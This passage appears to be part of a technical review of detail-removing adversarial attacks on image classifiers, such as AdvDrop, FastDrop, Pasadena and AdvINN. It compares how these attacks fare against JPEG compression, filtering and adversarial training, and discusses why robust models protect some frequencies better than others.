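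The curve passes through every multiple of the step and rises most steeply halfway between neighboring multiples, where ordinary rounding jumps. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how sharp the rise is. The curve is almost a staircase when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and hardly changes the coefficient when $\alpha$ is close to 1. The formula above follows Gong and colleagues, because the one that Duan and colleagues print has a different midpoint and scale and would not round correctly.

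For the coefficient of 37 with a step of 60, the smooth version gives 37.6 at $\alpha = 0.5$, 41.0 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 51.3 at $\alpha = 0.001$, approaching the 60 that ordinary rounding gives. Its slope is more useful than its value because it indicates that the coefficient will vanish at larger steps. If the step grows from 60 to 61 at $\alpha = 0.1$, the smooth result falls from 41.0 to 40.8, while the ordinary result rises from 60 to 61. Duan and colleagues lower $\alpha$ gradually during the attack, so that the search starts with informative gradients and ends with nearly exact rounding.

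With ordinary rounding instead of this substitute, AdvDrop succeeded on only 5.0% of images. A formula from Shin and Song, which adds the cube of the rounding remainder to the nearest multiple, raised this to 65.2%. It has a usable slope between jumps but still jumps by three quarters of a step at each midpoint. The curve from Gong and colleagues reached 97.2%. The targeted attack with a bound of 20 had the same success rate, so Duan and colleagues probably used that setting for the comparison.

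### Results on an undefended network

Duan and colleagues attacked 2,000 ImageNet images that ResNet-50 classified correctly, so mistakes on unmodified images do not inflate the success rates. They allowed 50 updates for untargeted attacks and 500 for targeted ones.

| Bound on the step sizes | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98.55% | 97.20% |
| 60 | 99.85% | 99.45% |
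| 100 | 100.00% | 99.95% |

Even the tightest bound was enough to fool the classifier on nearly every image. In the untargeted attack, the two looser bounds should give the same results, since 50 updates of size 1 can raise a step from 1 to at most 51. Their results differ by about three images in 2,000, which could be chance, or the program may have changed the steps by more than the published rule allows. In the targeted attack with a bound of 100, the success rate passed 99% after an average of 61 updates.

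With a bound of 100, AdvDrop's image files were also 36% smaller on average than the originals, because an image with fewer distinct coefficient values is easier to compress. PGD made files larger because the noise it adds is hard to compress. The smaller files are good evidence that AdvDrop reduces the information in an image, even though it enlarges some coefficients.

### Chosen and indiscriminate removal

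Duan and colleagues deleted whole frequency bands from images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, to test whether a network fails on any image with less detail. If it did, the attacker's choice of table would hardly matter.

| Deleted band | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| High | 86.5% |
| Middle | 84.4% |
| Low | 30.0% |

With the high frequencies removed, the network still labeled 86.5% of the images correctly. After AdvDrop, which also removes mostly high-frequency information, it labeled fewer than 2% correctly. The low frequencies matter far more to accuracy, but they also hold most of a photograph's energy, and people have trouble recognizing an image without them too, so an attacker would gain little by simply deleting them.

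Reducing the number of brightness levels also had a mild effect at first. Accuracy was 99.9% with 6 bits per pixel value and 93.5% with 4 bits, but fell to 11.1% with 2 bits, which leaves four levels.

The band test leaves some room for doubt because deletion only weakens components, while AdvDrop can also strengthen them. JPEG is a closer comparison because it rounds the same coefficients in the same blocks as AdvDrop, and it also rounds in both directions. At the very low quality setting of 10, where the standard brightness table has no rounding step smaller than 50, accuracy on clean images fell below 60%. AdvDrop lowered accuracy far more with no step larger than about 20, so the particular combination of steps must matter much more than how coarse they are.

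Duan and colleagues also compared where AdvDrop removed detail with the regions that most influenced the network's decision, which they identified using a method called Grad-CAM. In a photograph of a cardoon, a thistle-like plant, the network relied mainly on the flower, and AdvDrop removed detail from both the flower and the green part beneath it. In a photograph of a penguin, the network relied on the head, but AdvDrop removed detail mostly from the body.

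The two regions can differ. If every block of a colour channel uses the same table, as in JPEG, the attacker chooses only 64 numbers per channel and cannot target a region directly. The table barely changes a patch of plain sky, where the fine-detail coefficients are already near zero, but it greatly changes feathers or fur. This would explain why Duan and colleagues saw the largest losses in richly textured areas.

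### FastDrop

AdvDrop is a white-box attack because the attacker needs gradients to choose the table. *A Few Seconds Can Change Everything* (Mou, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) introduced FastDrop, which needs only the label the model returns. The attacker deletes parts of the image's Fourier transform in a fixed order until the label changes, then restores as much as possible while keeping the image mislabeled.

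The attacker changes only the amplitude of each wave and leaves its phase alone. For an image 224 pixels wide and high, the amplitudes form a 224 × 224 grid, which the attacker divides into 112 nested square rings, each one cell wide. The attacker averages the amplitude in each ring, sorts the rings from weakest to strongest and sets them to zero in that order. At the start, the attacker deletes several rings at a time because the weakest ones have so little amplitude. After each deletion, the attacker converts the result back into an image and queries the model.

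Mou and colleagues place the low frequencies towards the edge of the grid, so the weakest rings are mostly those near the centre, which hold the finest patterns. Deleting the rings from the centre outwards, without sorting them, gave almost the same results. The outermost rings also contain waves that are fine in one direction but nearly constant in the other, so these waves tend to remain until late in the process.

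Once the label changes, the attacker tries restoring the deleted rings one at a time, starting with the most recently deleted. If the image keeps its wrong label, the attacker keeps the ring, and otherwise deletes it again. The attacker then makes a second pass, because restoring some rings may make it possible to restore others that failed the first time. Two passes gave perturbations 38% smaller than one pass, and further passes did not shrink them more. The attacker can skip restoration if the perturbation is already small enough.

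FastDrop removes components more literally than AdvDrop does. It sets a wave's amplitude to zero, which removes its phase too, and it makes no wave stronger. The squared l2 norm of the perturbation equals the energy of the deleted waves, apart from any rounding or clipping of pixels, so deleting weak rings first keeps the perturbation small. When Mou and colleagues deleted the strongest rings first instead, the median l2 norm on ResNet-50 rose from 14.9 to 164.6, a typical change of more than 40% of the brightness range, and the attack needed 63.4 queries instead of 13.7.

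The table compares FastDrop with three other attacks that use only the classifier's output labels, tested on 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50. The number of queries was tuned so that the perturbations were of similar size. HSJA and GeoDA estimate the direction of the decision boundary from repeated queries, and BOA searches a small subspace using a statistical model of the classifier's earlier answers.

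| Attack | Success rate | Median l2 norm | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastDrop | 100% | 15.0 | 13.7 |
| GeoDA, in a subspace | 100% | 15.0 | 453.3 |
| HSJA | 100% | 15.1 | 1,245.0 |
| GeoDA, full space | 100% | 15.3 | 1,817.7 |
| BOA, at most 1,000 queries | 67.4% | 20.0 | 359.8 |

FastDrop is efficient because it has so few options to try. Its first stage follows a single sequence of at most 112 steps from the full photograph to a blank image. The 100% success rate is less impressive than it looks, because the deletion continues until the label changes, and the network will nearly always give a blank image a different label from the original photograph.

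The size of the perturbation is a better test, and FastDrop's perturbations are fairly large. A norm of 15.0 across 150,528 values means that a value typically changes by nearly 4% of the brightness range. The mean squared error is about 0.0015, above the threshold of 0.001 that Guo and colleagues set for success. SimBA-DCT, which also uses the model's scores, needed far more queries on the same type of network but produced an average norm of only 3.06. An optional search between the original and attacked images, which takes nine more queries, lowered FastDrop's norm only to 13.4.

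If a photograph's pixel values have a standard deviation of a quarter of the brightness range, removed detail with a norm of 15.0 accounts for about 2.4% of the photograph's energy, excluding average brightness. Removing a few per cent of the picture's variation, mostly in its finer components, therefore caused the network's mistakes.

Restoration sometimes fools the classifier when deletion alone has failed. It raised FastDrop's success rate from 98.4% to 100% on ImageNet images with ResNet-50, and from 85.8% to 100% on images from STL-10, a dataset with ten classes. Mou and colleagues attribute this to unexplained dependencies between rings. Deleting rings in order tries only 112 of the many possible combinations, and restoration tries others. Chance may also help explain why deletion alone failed more often on STL-10, because a blank image is more likely to receive the correct label when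 there are only ten labels.

Mou and colleagues also attacked two commercial image-recognition services with ImageNet photographs. FastDrop changed the top label on Baidu's service for every image, after 5.1 queries on average, and on Tencent's for 99.9% of images, after 18.5. The reduction in queries compared with other attacks was smaller for small images. On CIFAR-10, FastDrop succeeded on 97.5% of images with 16.0 queries, while GeoDA in the full space succeeded on all of them with 87.2. Mou and colleagues did not attempt targeted attacks, where deleting in a fixed order gives the attacker little control over the resulting label.

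### Denoising that misleads

Cameras and phones often remove noise from pictures automatically, and an attacker could tamper with that step. *Pasadena* (Cheng, Guo and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that starts with a noisy photograph and returns one that looks cleaner but is misclassified. In the paper's main example, Inception v4 recognised a noisy phone picture of a moped with 21.7% confidence, and ordinary denoising raised this to 23.1%. The adversarially denoised picture looked cleaner than the original, but the network labelled it a comic book.

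The denoiser replaces each pixel with a weighted combination of itself and its neighbours, and every pixel has its own set of weights, called a kernel. If $x_j$ are the noisy pixel values in the neighbourhood of pixel $i$, the output is

$$x'_i = \sum_{j} x_j\,\big(M_i\, k^{\text{adv}}_{ij} + (1 - M_i)\, k^{\text{clean}}_{ij}\big).$$

A network trained for denoising provides the kernels $k^{\text{clean}}$. The attacker optimises the kernels $k^{\text{adv}}$ to raise the classifier's loss, with a penalty for large differences from the clean kernels. The map $M$, with values between 0 and 1, sets how much each pixel is used for the attack. Cheng and colleagues concentrate the map on the edges of objects, where changes affect the classifier more, and apply ordinary denoising to most of the image.

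If a pixel of value 110 has neighbours of 90 and 100, averaging the three with equal weights gives 100. Weights of 0.5 for the pixel, 0.2 for the neighbour of 90 and 0.3 for the neighbour of 100 give 103, which is equally plausible as a denoised value. The attacker makes thousands of such choices, each time favouring weights that mislead the network. The optimisation limits how many neighbours a kernel may use, but it does not require the weights to be positive or to add up to one, so a kernel can also sharpen the image, adding contrast that the photograph did not have.

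Pasadena mostly removes unwanted noise and hides its adversarial changes in the denoising, whereas AdvDrop coarsens real texture. Cheng and colleagues report that Pasadena has higher success rates and transfers better than earlier attacks. A comparison of perturbation sizes would be hard to interpret, though, because the difference between Pasadena's noisy input and its output includes all the legitimate denoising.

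### Removing and adding at the same time

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via Invertible Neural Networks*, combine the two approaches in an attack called AdvINN. They write the attacked image as

$$x' = x - r + a,$$

where $r$ is information removed from the photograph and $a$ is information added from a second image that represents the target class. The second image can be a real photograph of that class, a general-purpose adversarial pattern, or a plain grey image that the attacker gradually adjusts until the classifier assigns it to the target class. The adjustable image gave the best results and needed only about a tenth as many updates as the general-purpose pattern.

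AdvINN first splits both images with a wavelet transform, which separates a coarse, half-size version of an image from three sets of fine differences. An invertible neural network then exchanges information between the two images. It outputs the attacked image and a residual image containing the information removed from the photograph, and anyone with the weights can recover the inputs exactly from these outputs. For each photograph, the attacker adjusts the weights to make the classifier choose the target class while keeping the attacked image close to the original. Changes to the coarse version carry twice the penalty of changes to the fine differences, so the attack mostly affects high frequencies.

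The invertible network's two outputs, the attacked image and the residual image, together preserve all the input information, but the attacked image alone can lose detail. The perturbation $a - r$ does not show how much information was added ($a$) and how much was removed ($r$), because it stays the same if both terms grow by equal amounts. To estimate $r$, Chen, Wang and colleagues keep the trained weights, replace the second input image with a constant one, and inspect the residual image. In an attack that made the classifier label a goldfinch as face powder, the lost information included fine detail and parts of the bird's outline.

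AdvINN and several other attacks were tested on 1,000 ImageNet images that ResNet-50 classified correctly. The three attacks in the table targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. A structural similarity of 1 means the attacked image is identical to the original.

| Targeted attack | Success rate | Largest pixel change (scale 0 to 1) | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
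| PGD | 90.2% | 0.04 | 0.881 |
| AdvDrop | 100% | 0.07 | 0.977 |
| AdvINN | 100% | 0.03 | 0.996 |

AdvINN changed the images least. AdvDrop's largest change is more than twice the stated budget of 8/255 (about 0.03), as expected from an attack that limits the size of its rounding steps rather than the change to each pixel. Chen, Wang and colleagues describe removal attacks as weak in the targeted setting, but AdvDrop's 100% success here does not support that for ImageNet. Their other criticism, that rounding each block separately leaves visible seams between blocks, is more plausible.

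On CIFAR-10, AdvDrop still reached the target on 97.7% of images, but it distorted them heavily. The largest pixel change averaged 0.46, and structural similarity fell to 0.570, compared with 0.995 for AdvINN. A CIFAR-10 image contains only 16 blocks, while an ImageNet photograph 224 pixels wide contains 784. A block that covers a patch of fur in the ImageNet photograph may cover an animal's whole head in the CIFAR-10 image, so coarsening its coefficients damages the shape as well as the texture.

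## How do defended models respond when detail is removed?

Detail-removing attacks often get past preprocessing defences, but there is little evidence that they defeat adversarial training. In tests by Duan and colleagues, AdvDrop, which misleads a classifier by rounding an image's DCT coefficients, succeeded on 80.0% of images after JPEG compression. It succeeded on 44.5% against an adversarially trained network, but the network would have misclassified many of those images without the attack. FastDrop, which deletes parts of an image's Fourier transform until the predicted label changes, had to remove considerably more to fool an adversarially trained network than an ordinary one.

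### AdvDrop after JPEG compression

Duan and colleagues compressed attacked images at JPEG quality 30, which coarsens most fine detail. AdvDrop's success rate was 80.0%, compared with 62.5% for PGD under an l-infinity budget. Both rates include any mistakes that compression alone causes, so the gap of 17.5 percentage points is more informative than either rate.

Part of the gap may come from perturbation size. AdvDrop has no pixel budget, and its largest pixel changes exceeded PGD's in the comparison by Chen, Wang and colleagues. A larger perturbation is more likely to survive compression, whether it adds detail or removes it.

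Duan and colleagues also tried median filtering, bit-depth reduction, and pixel deflection, which overwrites randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the image. They conclude that current defences are less effective against AdvDrop than against earlier attacks.

### Why a filter cannot put detail back

A good denoiser can remove most of the grainy noise an attacker adds. If the attacker smooths away texture instead, the denoiser has no noise to remove and returns the smoothed image almost unchanged.

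AdvDrop's rounding discards the original coefficients, so a defence cannot reverse it. A network trained to restore photographs could fill in plausible texture, but that texture would be based on other photographs and might lack the features that the classifier relied on.

A cruder filter, which deletes all fine components, gives a different result. Let $g$ be such a filter and $r$ the fine detail that an attacker removed from the photograph $x$. Because $g$ is linear and deletes everything in $r$,

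$$g(x - r) = g(x) - g(r) = g(x).$$

The filtered image is the same with or without the attack, so the attacker's choice of which detail to remove no longer matters. The label depends only on whether the classifier can recognise the filtered photograph, and ResNet-50 still recognised most images without their high frequencies. An attack that only deleted high frequencies would therefore usually fail against this filter.

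AdvDrop also rounds coarser coefficients, some of them upwards, and JPEG keeps many of these. The table below follows four invented coefficients through AdvDrop and then through JPEG. AdvDrop uses a step size of 21, the largest allowed under a bound of 20. JPEG uses a step size of 18, which the standard brightness table gives to one of the lowest frequencies at quality 30.

| Original coefficient | After AdvDrop | Original after JPEG | Attacked version after JPEG |
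|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 28 | 21 | 36 | 18 |
| 33 | 42 | 36 | 36 |

Compression cancels the attack on the coefficients of 5 and 33 by making the original and attacked versions equal. The coefficient of 10 remains after compression in the clean image but is missing from the attacked one. For the coefficient of 28, compression increases the difference from 7 to 18. JPEG is therefore an unreliable defence against changes to the coefficients it keeps, and these changes probably explain much of AdvDrop's success after compression.

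### FastDrop against the same kinds of filter

Mou and colleagues tested FastDrop against several preprocessing defences for ResNet-50. The table compares FastDrop's success rates on ImageNet with those of attacks that add perturbations of broadly similar size.

| Attack | No defence | 4 bits per pixel value | Median filter | Pixel deflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastDrop | 100% | 99.5% | 90.1% | 44.8% |
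| HSJA | 100% | 99.7% | 98.5% | 15.2% |
| GeoDA, full space | 100% | 100% | 98.3% | 18.7% |
| GeoDA, in a subspace | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 47.4% |
| BOA | 67.4% | 64.1% | 65.9% | 67.7% |

Reducing bit depth made little difference to any attack. Median filtering stopped about 10% of FastDrop's images but fewer than 2% of those from HSJA and GeoDA, so a smoothing filter can work better against attacks that remove detail than against attacks that add perturbations.

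Pixel deflection stopped more than half of FastDrop's images, although it cannot have recovered the deleted waves. This is probably because FastDrop stops deleting waves as soon as the label changes, which leaves many images just past the decision boundary. A small random change can push such an image back across the boundary, restoring the correct label without restoring the detail.

HSJA and full-space GeoDA also produce images near the decision boundary, and pixel deflection stopped more than 80% of them. FastDrop was harder to stop than these two attacks, but no harder than GeoDA in a subspace. It was much easier to stop than BOA, whose success rate did not fall at all. Attacks can therefore also get past this defence without removing detail.

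The JPEG results are better evidence that filtering has trouble undoing attacks that remove detail. HSJA and GeoDA succeeded more often as the quality setting fell, which Mou and colleagues attribute to heavy compression damaging the photograph itself. FastDrop's success rate was lowest at a quality of about 40 and rose at both higher and lower settings. Mild compression can erase a faint added pattern while leaving the photograph easy to recognise, but it changes little in an image that has already lost its fine detail.

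Mou and colleagues also tried TWIS, which checks images for signs of an attack. FastDrop's success rate was 96.7%, compared with 84–90% for the other attacks. BOA's rate was higher with TWIS than with no defence, so the success rates in this test probably cover only images that had already fooled the network. Mou and colleagues claim only that FastDrop is about as strong as other leading attacks against traditional defences, a more modest claim than Duan and colleagues make for AdvDrop.

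### How many of AdvDrop's successes were ordinary mistakes?

Duan and colleagues computed AdvDrop and several other attacks on an undefended model, then transferred them to an adversarially trained network. AdvDrop succeeded on 44.5% of images, and the other attacks succeeded on 41.6% to 43.0%. Adversarial training on ImageNet greatly lowers accuracy on clean images, so these rates may include many images that the network would misclassify without an attack.

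MadryLab's *robustness* software library documents three adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet. Their clean error rates on the full validation set range from 37.6% to 52.1%, compared with 23.9% for the standard ResNet-50.

However, the full validation set may not be the right comparison. In their main experiment, Duan and colleagues used only images that the standard ResNet-50 classified correctly. If they did the same here, the adversarially trained network would have made fewer mistakes without an attack than it does on the full set, because images that one network classifies correctly are usually easier for others.

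The library's figures still give a minimum for the share of images that the standard network gets right but an adversarially trained network misclassifies. The standard network is right on 76.13% of the validation images, and the network trained with an l2 budget of 3 is right on 57.90%. Even if the standard network is also right on all of that 57.90%, the adversarially trained network recognises at most 57.90/76.13, or 76.1%, of the images that the standard network gets right, so it misclassifies at least 23.9% of them. The same calculation for all three networks gives the following results.

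| Training budget | Clean error, all images | Minimum clean error on images the standard network gets right | Minimum as a share of AdvDrop's 44.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2, 3 | 42.1% | 23.9% | 54% |
| l-infinity, 4/255 | 37.6% | 18.0% | 40% |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 52.1% | 37.1% | 83% |

If the target was one of these networks, at least 40–83% of AdvDrop's successes were mistakes the network would have made without an attack. The true share is probably higher, because the minimum assumes that the adversarially trained network never recognises an image that the standard one misses. If Duan and colleagues did not select the images, mistakes on the unaltered images would account for about 95% of the successes on the l2-trained network and 84% on the network trained with a budget of 4/255.

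The success rates of quite different attacks were also within three percentage points of one another, which is easiest to explain if most of each rate consists of the same mistakes the defended network makes without an attack. Sharma and colleagues had similarly found that, on CIFAR-10, attacks transferred from an undefended model barely raised a PGD-trained network's error. Running the defended network on the unattacked images would settle the question.

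AdvDrop beat the best of the other attacks by only 1.5 percentage points, or 30 images if the test used 2,000. The claim that AdvDrop is harder to defend against is therefore much better supported for JPEG than for adversarial training, which Duan and colleagues call the most effective defence they tested.

A low success rate in transfer also does not rule out a much higher one in a white-box attack, where AdvDrop would use the network's own gradients. AdvDrop adjusts its rounding steps to exploit one model's weaknesses, and an adversarially trained network may have different ones. MadryLab reports that PGD with access to the l2-trained network's gradients raises that network's error from 42.1% to 64.9% within the training budget.

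### FastDrop against an adversarially trained network

Mou and colleagues avoided the transfer problem by directly querying an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from the MadryLab library. FastDrop succeeded on every image but needed larger changes and more queries than on the standard network. HSJA, which adds a perturbation, also performed worse on the defended model.

| Attack and measurement | Standard ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
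|---|---|---|
| FastDrop, median l2 norm | 15.0 | 25.1 |
| FastDrop, average queries | 13.7 | 43.4 |
| HSJA, l2 norm | 15.1 | 30.8 |
| HSJA, queries | 1,245 | 3,216 |

Energy grows with the square of the norm, so FastDrop had to remove about 2.8 times as much energy from a typical image. By the earlier estimate for a typical photograph, the share of variation removed rises from about 2.4% to 6.7%. This fits the evidence that adversarially trained networks depend less on fine detail, which FastDrop mostly deletes first.

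The extra queries probably come partly from the restoration stage, which Mou and colleagues ran on ImageNet images only when the deletion produced a norm above 44. On the standard network, the attack averaged 10.9 queries without restoration and 13.7 with it, so few images can have needed much restoration. More detail must be deleted before an adversarially trained network changes its label, so more images would exceed the threshold.

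FastDrop's 100% success rate on both networks does not reflect this difference, because the attacker can keep deleting information until the image is blank. A success rate measures robustness only if there is a stated limit on how much the attacker can change the image.

Judging by the medians, FastDrop would have fooled the standard network on about half of the images under an l2 norm limit of 15.0, and the adversarially trained one on fewer than half. BOA seems to have worked under a fixed limit, since its reported norm on the standard network was exactly 20.0. Its success rate fell from 67.4% on the standard network to 23.6% on the adversarially trained one.

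Testing at a single distortion budget can also be misleading. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, attacked an l2-trained ResNet-50 by warping images. The network seemed robust when the distortions were small, but larger ones showed that its robustness had not transferred to warping. They therefore measure accuracy at six distortion sizes for each attack. Mou and colleagues report only the median and average size of FastDrop's changes, and only the median for the adversarially trained network.

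FastDrop's changes are also large by the usual standards, with a median l2 norm of 25.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by 8/255 gives an l2 norm of 12.2, and changing every value by 16/255 gives 24.3, the largest norm possible within a 16/255 budget. PGD at 16/255 leaves the two l-infinity-trained networks in the MadryLab library with accuracies of only 1.4% and 4.8%, so an attacker with their gradients could fool them almost every time with smaller changes than FastDrop's median.

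### White-box removal attacks on robust models

An attacker who knows a robust model's gradients could choose which detail to remove much more precisely than FastDrop does. For removals that fit within the model's training budget, PGD results give a rough limit on the damage, since the budget covers both adding and removing detail. On MadryLab's l2-trained network, PGD at a norm of 3 lowered accuracy to 35.2% after 20 steps and 35.1% after 100. Because the extra steps made so little difference, a removal attack of the same size would probably not do much more damage.

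That budget allows very little detail to be removed. For the typical photograph used earlier, a norm of 3 corresponds to about 0.1% of the variation. AdvDrop and FastDrop can remove far more while leaving an image recognisable, so PGD tests within the training budget do not bound the damage from these larger changes.

Kang and colleagues come close to testing such changes with an attack in JPEG's coefficient space. The attacker uses PGD to change the DCT coefficients, with a limit on how much each one can change, then rounds the result and converts it back into pixels. The attack can reduce coefficients as well as increase them, but it does not favor removal and can create patterns that were not in the photograph.

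They combined this attack with five others, including warping, simulated fog and simulated snow, and tested models trained on 100 ImageNet classes. They scored each model's accuracy under an attack as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by training against that attack. Averaged over the six attacks, ordinary training scored 14.0, l-infinity training scored 42.3 with a budget of 4/255 and 31.8 with a budget of 32/255, and the best l2-trained model scored 50.7. Adversarial training therefore gives considerable protection against unfamiliar changes, but increasing the l-infinity budget eventually reduces it. The average does not show how much of this protection applies to detail removal.

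Another way to remove information is to cover part of the image. In *Inequality Phenomenon in $l_{\infty}$-Adversarial Training, and Its Unrealized Threats* (2023), Duan, who was also AdvDrop's first author, and colleagues studied l-infinity-trained networks that depend heavily on a few features. Replacing those features with noise or a blank patch easily fooled the networks. *Releasing Inequality Phenomenon in $\ell_{\infty}$-norm Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation* (2023) describes a training method that spreads this dependence more evenly and reduces error under such occlusion by up to 16%, while preserving robustness to ordinary attacks. Covering a feature removes coarse shapes as well as fine texture and adds the edges of the patch, so these results don't show how the networks would respond to AdvDrop's selective rounding.

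No one seems to have published a test of AdvDrop using a robust ImageNet model's own gradients, although Duan and colleagues have released the code. Standard tools don't cover this either. *EasyRobust* (2025), a library for testing robust vision models, lists PGD, APGD, FAB, Square and AutoAttack, which search for norm-limited perturbations and aren't designed to remove detail. RobustBench also ranks models by their accuracy within a norm budget. Several of its leading CIFAR-10 models classify about 93% of clean images correctly and about 71% under attack, but those figures don't measure how well the models handle larger losses of detail. AdvDrop badly distorts images as small as CIFAR-10's, so it would be better to test it on robust ImageNet models.

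## Why does adversarial training protect some frequencies better than others, and can that be changed?

Training on low-frequency attacks can teach models to resist them, so the weakness that Sharma and colleagues found was not inevitable. It probably arose partly because the attacks used in training rarely produced smooth perturbations. But low frequencies also carry much of the information that identifies an object. A robust model has to use that information, so it remains partly vulnerable to low-frequency attacks. Researchers have since tried several ways of changing which frequencies a robust model relies on. The gains over ordinary PGD training have been a few percentage points at most, and none of these experiments used an attack confined to low frequencies.

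### Three explanations

One possible cause is that the training attack seldom finds smooth perturbations, so the model learns less about resisting them. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias*, attribute the uneven protection to adversarial perturbations being concentrated at high frequencies. If they are right, training on low-frequency attacks should remove the weakness.

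A gap of this kind is more likely in ensemble adversarial training than in PGD training. Perturbations computed on the fixed, undefended models in ensemble training stay grainy however robust the new model becomes. PGD training attacks the current model, so its perturbations have to change once that model resists fine noise. This is consistent with the lower frequencies PGD used against a trained CIFAR-10 network.

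Another possibility is that a model has to rely on low frequencies because they show what the object is. Maiya and colleagues point out that blurring an image can remove a grainy perturbation and leave the object recognisable, but deleting the low frequencies removes the object along with any smooth perturbation. When they deleted frequencies during training on TinyImageNet and ImageNet, removing nearly all of the highest quarter had little or no effect on performance, while removing the lowest quarter caused a large drop. If the class information is the cause, low-frequency robustness should be hard to learn, or should greatly reduce clean accuracy, even when the training attack covers low frequencies.

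Adversarial training may shift a model's reliance from high frequencies to low ones. If so, making an ordinary model rely more on low frequencies by other means should reproduce some of the gains and losses. Maiya and colleagues reject this shift as a general explanation because their ImageNet and TinyImageNet models already responded most to low and middle frequencies before adversarial training.

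Part of that disagreement comes from the word "shift", which can refer to a share or an amount. Suppose training reduces the low-frequency part of a model's gradient from length 2 to 1, and the high-frequency part from 6 to 0.5. The low frequencies' share of the gradient's energy (its squared length) rises from 10% to 80%, but the model becomes half as sensitive to them. A model can therefore rely more on low frequencies, relative to high ones, and still be harder to fool with a smooth perturbation than it was before training.

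### How the explanations fit together

A shift towards low frequencies could occur even if the training attack covered every frequency equally. For example, a classifier might tell dogs from cats by one coarse feature and one fine feature. The coarse feature is +10 for dogs and −10 for cats, and the fine feature is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. An attacker can change either feature by 2.

Both features are reliable on clean images. Under attack, a dog's coarse feature is still at least 8, but its fine feature can fall to −1, which points to a cat. The best robust model therefore ignores the fine feature. An attack can then fool it only on photographs whose coarse feature is unusually faint, such as a dog with a value of 1.5, and only by changing low frequencies.

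In this example, the model shifts to low frequencies because the class information there is strong enough to survive an attack. Gaps in the training attacks could make its low-frequency weakness worse. So all three explanations can be true at once, unless the claim about class information means that no training can help at low frequencies. Training on low-frequency attacks would test that stronger claim.

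### Training on low-frequency attacks

Maiya and colleagues ran this test by restricting the perturbations in the usual min-max objective to chosen frequencies. They trained models on attacks confined to each of four equal bands. They then trained 64 models per dataset, one for each pattern in an 8 × 8 DCT block, and attacked each at all 64 frequencies, for a total of 4,096 combinations.

The models resisted attacks at the frequencies used in their training. This held for low frequencies on every dataset, so a network can learn to withstand smooth perturbations and still recognise objects. This is strong evidence that low-frequency weakness is avoidable. It also makes it more plausible that the older ImageNet network was weak because of a gap in its training attacks, but Maiya and colleagues did not retrain that network, so the cause remains unsettled.

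They say the finding contradicts Yin and colleagues, who reported that training on low-frequency noise did not help against low-frequency corruption. The two results conflict less than that suggests, because Yin and colleagues' random noise did help against low-frequency waves, though not against fog.

Models trained on middle or high frequencies resisted attacks over a fairly broad range of frequencies, while models trained on low frequencies resisted attacks over a narrower range. The sign function turns smooth waves into hard-edged ones, which leaks energy into other frequencies, but this probably doesn't explain the difference. In a row of eight pixels, about 18% of the energy leaks from both the lowest-frequency non-constant cosine and the highest-frequency one.

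A better explanation may be that the type of training attack affects which reliable features a model can still use. A model trained against fine perturbations can use coarse shapes, which take a larger change to disguise, whereas one trained against smooth perturbations may rely more on fine detail, which a small change can corrupt. Replacing ordinary training attacks with smooth ones would therefore risk making the model more vulnerable to fine perturbations, and a mixture of the two would be safer.

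### Pushing a model towards low or high frequencies

If adversarial training makes a model robust by shifting it to low frequencies, a developer could cause that shift directly instead of training on attacks. Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, did this by adding a term to the training loss. It depends on the model's Jacobian, by which they mean the derivatives of the classification loss with respect to the pixels, $J = \nabla_x L$.

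They take the Fourier transform of $J$ and keep only the magnitudes. For one row of $l$ magnitudes $M_1, \dots, M_l$, ordered from the lowest frequency to the highest, they define the low-frequency bias as

$$B = \prod_{i=1}^{l} M_i^{\alpha_i},$$

where the exponents $\alpha_i$ fall in equal steps from 1 to −1. For a whole image, they compute this product along every row and column of the transform and add up the results. Training then minimises

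$$L - \lambda \log B.$$

A positive $\lambda$ pushes the model towards low frequencies, and a negative one pushes it towards high frequencies.

With four magnitudes, the exponents are 1, 1/3, −1/3 and −1. Magnitudes of 8, 4, 2 and 1 give a bias of about 10.1, and the same magnitudes in reverse order give about 0.1. Doubling all four magnitudes doesn't change the bias, because the exponents add up to zero. The term therefore rewards a different balance between frequencies but doesn't directly reduce the model's overall sensitivity.

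Chan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The table gives accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts.

| Training | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.17% | 0% | 0.13% | 0.05% |
| Ordinary, pushed low | 0.14% | 0% | 0.08% | 0.04% |
| Single-step adversarial | 0.52% | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0% |
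| Single-step adversarial, pushed low | 19.6% | 46.3% | 23.4% | 18.9% |
| Single-step adversarial with GradAlign | 46.6% | 47.0% | 23.9% | 17.8% |
| PGD adversarial | 56.8% | 49.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% |

Chan and colleagues pushed an ordinary model to rely more on low frequencies, but it gained no robustness. This shift is therefore not enough by itself, at least at the strengths they used. They found that a stronger push lowered overall performance.

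Single-step adversarial training often fails through gradient masking. Adding the push as an extra term prevented this failure on three datasets and brought accuracy close to that of PGD training. On SVHN, results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points.

The frequency term may have worked by making the loss surface smoother, rather than because it targeted low frequencies. GradAlign also smooths the loss surface, by keeping the gradient's direction similar at neighbouring points, and it prevents the same failure without using frequency information. Its results were almost the same as the frequency term's on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and much better on SVHN.

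Adding the term to single-step training improved robustness but reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.8% to 79.9%, about the same as after PGD training. Chan and colleagues describe clean accuracy as improving on all four datasets, but their figures show an improvement only on TinyImageNet, from 45.9% to 47.4%.

They used everyday corruptions to see how the push affected different frequencies. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies for single-step adversarial training, averaged over five severity levels.

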